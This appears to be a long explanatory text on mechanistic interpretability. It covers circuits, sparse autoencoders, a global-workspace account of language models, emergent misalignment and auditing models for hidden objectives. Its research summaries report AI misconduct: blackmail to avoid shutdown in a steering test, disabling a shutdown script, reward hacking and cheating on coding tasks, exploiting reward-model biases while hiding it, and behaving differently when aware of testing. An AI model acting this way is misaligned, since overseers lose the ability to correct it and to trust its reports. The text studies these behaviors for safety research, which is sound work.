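Knowing what a network computes can help researchers find out how. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked much messier than those trained on addition, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyzed them with a tool suited to multiplication. The networks convert multiplication into addition, as people once did with logarithm tables. For example, when divided by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. A researcher who looked for patterns suited to addition would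 have concluded that the networks had no simple algorithm.

But the task can also suggest the wrong algorithm, even when we know some of the model's features. Language models have circular features for months and days, and rotating them would be a natural way to do calendar arithmetic. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead reuses its ordinary decimal addition circuit to work out, say, which month comes six months after August.

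### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that people already understood completely, a 1970s chip called the MOS 6502. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brains with damage in particular places. Some transistors were essential for one game and unnecessary for the other two. Each of these does a small, general job that only one of the games happened to depend on in the test, so it would be wrong to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. They also recorded the transistors' activity. In some transistors, it varied closely with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although their job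 was not to represent brightness.

These findings were tidy and reproducible, but they did not lead to the explanation an engineer would give, in which the chip fetches instructions, decodes them and moves numbers between storage and an arithmetic unit. More data would not have helped much, because Jonas and Kording could already record every transistor and disable any they chose.

Interpretability researchers have the same kind of access and use similar methods. A latent that fires on text about deception, and whose removal makes a model less deceptive, could be the equivalent of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The best interpretability work goes further than the methods Jonas and Kording tried. Nanda and colleagues worked out what operation neurons performed and could then replace them with formulas, which nobody could do for a transistor knowing only that *Donkey Kong* depends on it.

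### From the top or from the bottom

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They point out that scientists usually study complex systems through their large-scale properties. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain a person's choices neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and use those patterns to monitor or steer a model.

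The weather analogy supports high-level theories, but it also shows what a good one needs. Meteorologists have variables such as pressure and temperature, equations that connect them, and an account of how they arise from molecules. Researchers who look for an honesty direction start with a human concept, which may not match how the network divides up its computation. Even if the direction predicts honest answers well, they still lack equations that connect it to other variables.

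Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK dictionaries and sparse transformers, defends the bottom-up approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from 2025, written after some teams had turned to more immediately practical work. He argues that understanding a mechanism in detail can distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behavior, such as whether a model is cooperating or scheming. He compares this to running a faulty program in a debugger instead of adding print statements, because a debugger can expose assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. He also expects future systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to anticipate when it will fail.

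Gao sees progress in circuits that have become simpler while remaining faithful. But the clearest examples come from small models or from models trained to have sparse connections, so they do not answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about compressing a large model. A purely top-down approach can also fall short. For example, nobody could have discovered the pizza algorithm by watching the network give correct answers.

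### A workspace in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives the most developed high-level account of a language model so far. It borrows from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel outside awareness. On this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays this role in Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

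Their tool is the Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs as words. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer changes the final layer at that position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts. If J is the average, U is the matrix that converts the final layer into scores for tokens, and h is an activation, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

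scores = U J h.

A high score for "spider" means that, averaged over many contexts, an activation like this one makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Each token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other tests, they made the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about different facts. This worked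 in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

Other uses of the same information do not depend on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, the number of characters in a line was absent from the J-space while the model was only deciding where to break lines, but appeared there when the researchers asked for the number.

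Gurnee and colleagues tested what depends on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, to avoid blocking its answer.

| Hardly affected | Badly damaged |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Reasoning in several steps |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without a passage |
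| Judging sentiment | Summarizing and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On the other tasks that ablation impaired, the model did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did without ablation. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because the text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

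The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but many of them correspond to related words. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time. The J-lens produces little interpretable output in the first third of the network, and it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token.

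The team's experiment on concept vectors had already shown that a small share of the variance can have most of the effect, and the same was true of unspoken intermediate steps. Swapping the part of a step inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the larger part outside it did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space content fixed.

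### How good a theory the workspace is

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so their influence on the model's reports follows partly from the method. It is more informative that these directions also carry unstated reasoning steps, and that later layers amplify them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

The account also led to a testable prediction. If a model reasons with things it might say, training what it would say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles if someone stopped it mid-task. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing the J-lens vectors for ethics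 and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks is less firmly established. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet the ablation badly damaged answers to trivia questions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance whether a given task will need the J-space. They suggest defining automatic tasks as those that do not need it, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

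The boundary of the J-space also depends on the lens. In October 2026 Anthropic described preliminary work on a new version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce noisy readings. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, commented on the work while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they find many parallels with the brain, including limited capacity and the wide availability of whatever enters the workspace. They also note that recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, whereas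 the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. They regard such details of implementation as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, a separation of levels much like the one Marr proposed.

Their theory also suggested new experiments. In the brain, a stimulus tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a blend of two country names, activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the workspace is needed to link items separated by a delay. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for the model to complete a sequence when the last word depended on a much earlier one, but not when it depended on the word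 just before it.

### What terms a theory would use

In Marr's scheme, features belong mainly to the middle level, because an algorithm needs a way to represent its inputs and outputs. In cases like modular addition, however, features only implement the terms of the explanation, which are angles, sums and candidate answers. One network uses a feature, a sine wave at a particular frequency, to represent an angle. Another network may use different frequencies and neurons, and the explanation still holds. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities even in a network that generates images.

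The workspace account is similar. It describes roles, such as being available for report or being readable by many processes, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens vectors as a subset of the model's features that fill those roles. A list of labelled features would not show those roles. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but it affected the answer only in the second case.

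High-level descriptions cannot replace lower-level ones. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what mechanism lets a representation into the J-space. Their account also does not explain how the model breaks lines without using the J-space, whereas the earlier study of curves and attention heads explains much of that. Until someone traces how information enters the J-space and how later layers use it, the account is partly what philosophers of mechanism call a sketch.

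A theory of how networks think would therefore probably state its general principles in terms of operations and roles, and use features to describe what implements them in a particular model. Researchers already use "feature" partly in this way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes that when researchers speak of "the" feature for a medical condition, they often mean several internal representations with slightly different contents, grouped because they play roughly the same role in the computation.

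## Whether knowing features and circuits predicts behavior

A theory of a network should let researchers predict what the network will do, whether the theory describes latents, circuits or more abstract operations. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) that researchers often predict how a model will respond to a change in its internals, but rarely predict its answers to unfamiliar inputs.

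### Four kinds of success

An account of a network can succeed in four ways, some much harder than others:

- Reproducing behavior that researchers have already seen. The superposition account of scaling laws mostly does this, because the laws were already known.
- Predicting held-out cases, meaning new examples of a familiar kind. A neuron's description passes this test if a model can use it to simulate the neuron's firing on new text.
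- Predicting the effect of an intervention, as when researchers edited a small model's weights by hand to change how it completes emoticons.
- Predicting a kind of behavior that nobody has yet observed. Researchers did this when they used the indirect-object circuit to work out that repeating a second name would confuse GPT-2.

A good summary of past behavior is enough to reproduce that behavior and predict similar cases. It helps much less with interventions and new kinds of behavior, which take the network outside what the summary covers. A prediction also has to come before the result, so researchers who try a thousand interventions and keep the ten that work have found something useful but haven't predicted much.

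### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

In a November 2025 research update, Anthropic describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. That is about what guessing would give, so the model was not picking the wrong answer every time.

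Latents that mark correct answers were still more active on the right answer in about 93% of cases, which suggests that the framing usually didn't change which answer the model represented as correct. But the attention heads that select an answer often attended to the wrong one, so the interference had to occur before a later layer could reverse a correct selection.

The researchers traced it to a latent they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this latent combines with latents for harmful phrases to reduce attention. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of latents. The refuse-and-redirect latent barely interacted directly with the latents for correct answers, although a direct interaction would have been the obvious guess.

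Suppressing this one latent restored accuracy to 93%. But the researchers tested the suppression on the same questions they had used to find the latent, and they did not compare it with a simple refusal direction, which might have worked as well.

Another experiment depended more on the details of the circuit. If harm latents reduce attention to an answer, then making the wrong answer seem more harmful should push the model toward the right one. It did, raising accuracy to 81%. Making the right answer seem less harmful should also have helped, but it did not do so consistently. The researchers suggest that the model's detection of harm may be spread over many latents and layers. They also found that the dictionary's reconstruction error interacts with the refuse-and-redirect latent in ways they do not understand. Knowing the circuit therefore led to a new intervention that worked, but it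 was not enough to predict reliably which interventions would work.

### What a latent's label predicts

Researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it most, but as with neurons, that text may be a poor guide to the latent's effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026). They found that a latent can be interpretable and affect the output without providing a stable direction for steering.

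Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied latents whose top examples were an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering with these latents at other strengths made one model adopt a contemplative voice and another speak as a collective "we". They also found three latents that could each be suppressed alone without harming unrelated tasks. Suppressing all three together reduced the model's answers to placeholder text, which adding up the three separate results would not have predicted.

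In a May 2026 update, Anthropic researchers tried to predict a latent's effects from the later latents it connects to. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", two latents for green are active, with similar top examples and similar effects on the output vocabulary. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other does nothing. The second latent feeds mainly into latents for hexadecimal color codes, so the researchers expected it to matter if they asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing it on that question changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

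They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one. The score was

(position of the correct latent − 1) / (number of latents − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With only the top examples, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each latent directly promotes improved this to 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. In a group of four, that would put the correct latent at position 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

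The improvement is modest, but the groups were deliberately difficult. The method also picked out a latent related to desperation in a test where an AI system learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Several latents looked relevant, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it. Of these latents, only that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone when amplified.

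Better labels can improve steering without any information about connections. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) selected labels differently from a widely used public collection. With the new labels, steering with latents worked about as well as a LoRA baseline and far better than in earlier tests. Some failures that researchers had blamed on dictionaries may therefore have come from poor labels.

### Personas and emergent misalignment

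In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million latents. They found the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most after finetuning on bad advice or insecure code, steered the original model with them, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

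The most effective latent, which the team calls the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the finetuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Finetuning on bad answers then amplifies the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest of their behavior. This explains why narrow training has such broad effects, which a label for a direction would not do.

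Two results come closer to a forecast. When the team mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activation rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive than before on other tests.

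The second result is the better evidence, because the main test had missed real misbehavior. The models trained on 5% bad data may have had nothing wrong with them, in which case an auditor who relied on the latent would have raised a false alarm.

The latent is also little help in predicting what form misbehavior will take. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and none of the finetuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched any single latent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehavior to look for, could elicit it easily, and had used brief, narrow finetuning that probably made the relevant change stand out.

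Later work found the same pattern in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in every misaligned model it studied. But most of the latents with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, so someone who wasn't looking for personas might have overlooked the important ones.

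*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) runs a stricter test. It identifies the subspace before any misaligned model exists, then intervenes on it and compares the results with those for matched random controls. Identifying the subspace first ensures that it doesn't merely describe an already misaligned model.

Persona vectors, also from 2025, are directions that correspond to character traits. Developers can use them to forecast how training data will change a model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method measures how far a training example's activations diverge from the original model's along the trait's direction. If v is that direction, the measure is roughly

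v · (activation for the training example) − v · (activation for the original model's own response).

A large difference means a training example is likely to shift the model's character, and the method catches some examples that ordinary content filters miss. Developers can use it before training, so it does forecast behavior. But it uses one direction for each trait, with no dictionary or circuit, and covers only traits that somebody thought to check.

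*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses an even simpler method to study what a model learned from finetuning. It subtracts the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and averages the differences over the first five tokens of unrelated texts. The average contains readable information about the subject of the finetuning.

### When a plain probe does better

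A linear probe is a classifier that learns a single direction from labeled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well linear probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on one set of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested on prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as requests to put a harmful sentence in capital letters.

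The team had predicted that if latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that relies on a few latents should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and do better on unfamiliar prompts. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

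The reconstruction error, meaning the information that the dictionary lost, was part of the problem. When the team trained plain probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, where a theory should be most useful.

The probe found a direction for harmful intent that worked almost perfectly, so this result doesn't count against the idea that networks represent properties as directions. The assumption that a few latents would capture the same property more cleanly failed. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, because the dictionary learned those concepts badly, or because the dictionary represents accidental patterns just as well as real ones. In hindsight, they were not sure that even an ideal dictionary should have outperformed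 the probe.

Some evidence suggests that the dictionaries are at fault. In a test on artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four current dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Comparisons on other tasks gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary probes by adding dictionary-based ones. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong, simple method to compare against.

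According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the model showed misalignment about 8% of the time. Steering thus uncovered behavior that ordinary testing missed, but here too, dictionary latents did no better than a simple steering vector.

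Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Consistent with this, the DeepMind team found through its latents that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Such a discovery gives researchers a hypothesis, but they still have to test what it predicts.

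### Circuits that change with the input

A circuit can fail to predict new cases because a model uses different mechanisms for inputs that look alike. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples of tasks that a model handles in different ways. Standard methods merged the mechanisms into a single circuit that was about as faithful as the separate circuits. Across four tasks and three models, the researchers also found evidence that examples of a single task can rely on different mechanisms. A circuit's average score can therefore hide that it explains only some examples.

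Even the indirect-object task may have more than one circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. The attention heads received different signals in each group and identified the right name in different ways. When the language changed, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them, so a list of the components would not have revealed the change.

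### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One way to enforce the last requirement is to take the model away and see how well the explanation does without it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this for explanations of ordinary prediction models. It builds a predictor g from nothing but the explanation, then scores how closely g matches the original model f on held-out inputs:

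quality of the explanation = R²(g, f).

A perfect match scores 1. An explanation that sounds convincing but doesn't say enough to reproduce the model's outputs will score poorly.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 720 small language models, which were finetuned to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions. Some of the models had been trained to explain their rule accurately, others had been trained to give a misleading explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

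| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Accurate explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance scores from RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Traced circuits | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP, the method that helped researchers find small circuits of neurons, estimates how much each fact influenced the decision. It consistently improved predictions, while latents and traced circuits gave no reliable benefit. A further analysis suggests this is because RelP's scores could usually distinguish facts in the hidden rule from other facts, but scores from latents did no better than chance. The latents mostly reflected the content of the facts rather than whether the model used them.

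The test is artificial. Its dictionaries came from a public collection for the underlying model, so they may have lacked latents for the newly trained rules. But the test was also easier than auditing a real model would be, because the rules were simple and the agent knew which ten facts could matter.

### Direction or mechanism

A pattern inside a network can predict behavior without explaining it, as a rooster's crow predicts the sunrise in Craver's example. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. A model could get every training example right either by checking whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or by checking whether they were properly nested. The two rules disagree on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not nested. Using only strings like those in training, the researchers looked for attention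 heads that tracked whether a closing parenthesis had come too early. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules disagree.

This correctly predicted behavior that could not be inferred from the training data. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of head got worse at following the nesting rule, while models with another type got better. The presence of the second type predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though those heads interfered with following it. The prediction therefore relied on a correlation across many models, not on what the heads do.

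*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that knowing a model's mechanism can help predict its behavior. The researchers tried to predict when Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after the prompt was changed, for example to a new language or different wording. In the indirect-object task, the model keeps track of whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. The researchers copied the activations that encode this position from a new sentence into familiar ones. If the mechanism is working on the new sentence, the model should output whichever name is in that position in each familiar sentence.

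When the researchers changed the language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. They then measured how well different methods could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Plain probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.607 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.767 |
| Probe on the activations that carry the position | 0.806 |
| Copying the position into familiar sentences | 0.997 |

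Knowing where the model stores the position made the probe much better, and knowing what the model does with it helped even more. Copying the relevant variable was the best method in eight of ten such tests across five tasks. This method requires running the model on the new input, so it predicts whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be.

The contrast with harmful intent suggests that working out a mechanism is worth the effort when a prediction depends on how one part of the model affects another. Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, so a direction that tracks it is enough to detect it. Most of the practical successes with personas are similar, because monitoring or suppressing a trait takes only one good direction, whether it comes from a dictionary or from labeled examples. Predicting whether a computation will work on an unfamiliar input requires knowing how the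 parts interact. Researchers also needed this knowledge to predict that the second green latent would matter for hex codes, and that making a wrong answer seem more harmful would help Claude choose the right one.

These predictions came from detailed knowledge of particular mechanisms, and their advantage shrinks when that knowledge is incomplete. For general-knowledge questions, Huang and colleagues knew little more than how the model handles the multiple-choice format. After they added distracting text, their method scored 0.81 and the model's own confidence scored 0.77. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence scored 0.93 and their method scored 0.86.

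## Whether interpretability could certify a model's goals

Researchers have had some success in predicting whether a model will answer correctly and how it will respond to a particular intervention. For safety, people would like to predict something much broader, that a model won't pursue an aim its developers would object to. An auditor who looks inside a model for such aims could be trying to do any of three things:

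- Find a bad goal. A single well-supported example is enough.
- Gather evidence about the model's goals, so that people can be more or less confident in it.
- Certify that the model has no bad goal of a specified kind, by establishing this to a stated standard for all relevant inputs.

An audit can provide good evidence and still fall short of a certificate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds such goals three-quarters of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, then

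chance of a hidden goal = (0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 0.027.

The risk has fallen from 10% to just under 3%, a worthwhile reduction. But this calculation requires knowing how often the audit misses a hidden goal. So far, researchers can measure that only for goals they planted themselves, not for goals that arise in ordinary training.

### What a goal could be inside a network

A goal could be a representation of a desired outcome, such as a high score from a grader, stored in the model's activations or weights. Later layers would use it to choose between actions. Researchers could then hope to find the representation, ablate it and watch the behavior change.

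A goal could also be a disposition, a tendency to bring about the same outcome in many situations and in different ways. For example, a model might regularly get more access to computer systems than its tasks require because training had rewarded dozens of separate habits. It would behave as if it wanted access, although no single part of it represented that aim.

On another view, a goal is an attitude that an interpreter ascribes to a system because it makes the best sense of what the system does. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, since each is an attitude toward a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. In his 2025 paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in these terms, as people explain one another. One challenge he sets them is "thought logging",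 building a system that records all of an AI's relevant propositional attitudes over time.

Sparse dictionaries mostly identify concepts, which are only part of what Chalmers asks for. A latent for deception could be active because the model is about to deceive a user, has detected a scam or is reading a spy novel, and an auditor needs to know which.

It is easy to ascribe the wrong goal to a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's team settled the question without looking at any activations. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority,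 the model always complied.

### An auditing game with a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a network that grades answers during training.)

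They planted the objective in two stages. First, they trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

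Four teams investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done to it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed to find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

Later work makes the dictionaries' contribution here look less impressive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a follow-up in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The dictionary may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents.

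### Describing activations in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that needs no list of latents. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, like a sparse autoencoder, but what passes between them is ordinary text. The verbalizer is a copy of the language model that takes in an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, made from the model's earlier layers, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

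‖h − ĥ‖².

A description that leaves out something important gives the reconstructor less information, so training rewards informative text. It doesn't directly reward text that is true or readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model, and they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

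By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered that share only slightly, so the useful information seems to be in the meaning of the text rather than in some code between the two parts.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is fairly good evidence that the text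 reflected something that influenced the choice, though the behavior was brittle and did not reappear through the model's public interface.

The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model intends can't be checked against that text, so it is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for them.

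They then returned to the model with the planted objective. This time they trained both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse dictionary on general text, without the synthetic documents. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Agents using the natural language autoencoder could succeed even without access to the training data, and its descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study by name. The sparse dictionary did not reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

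This audit is less realistic than it sounds. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had located a relevant feature there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned some of the biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The tool helped agents connect the odd behaviors to a common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number they found.

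### Audits of released models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions had referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

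In another case, which looked more worrying, the model used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and attended more strongly to that result than to the tool's output.

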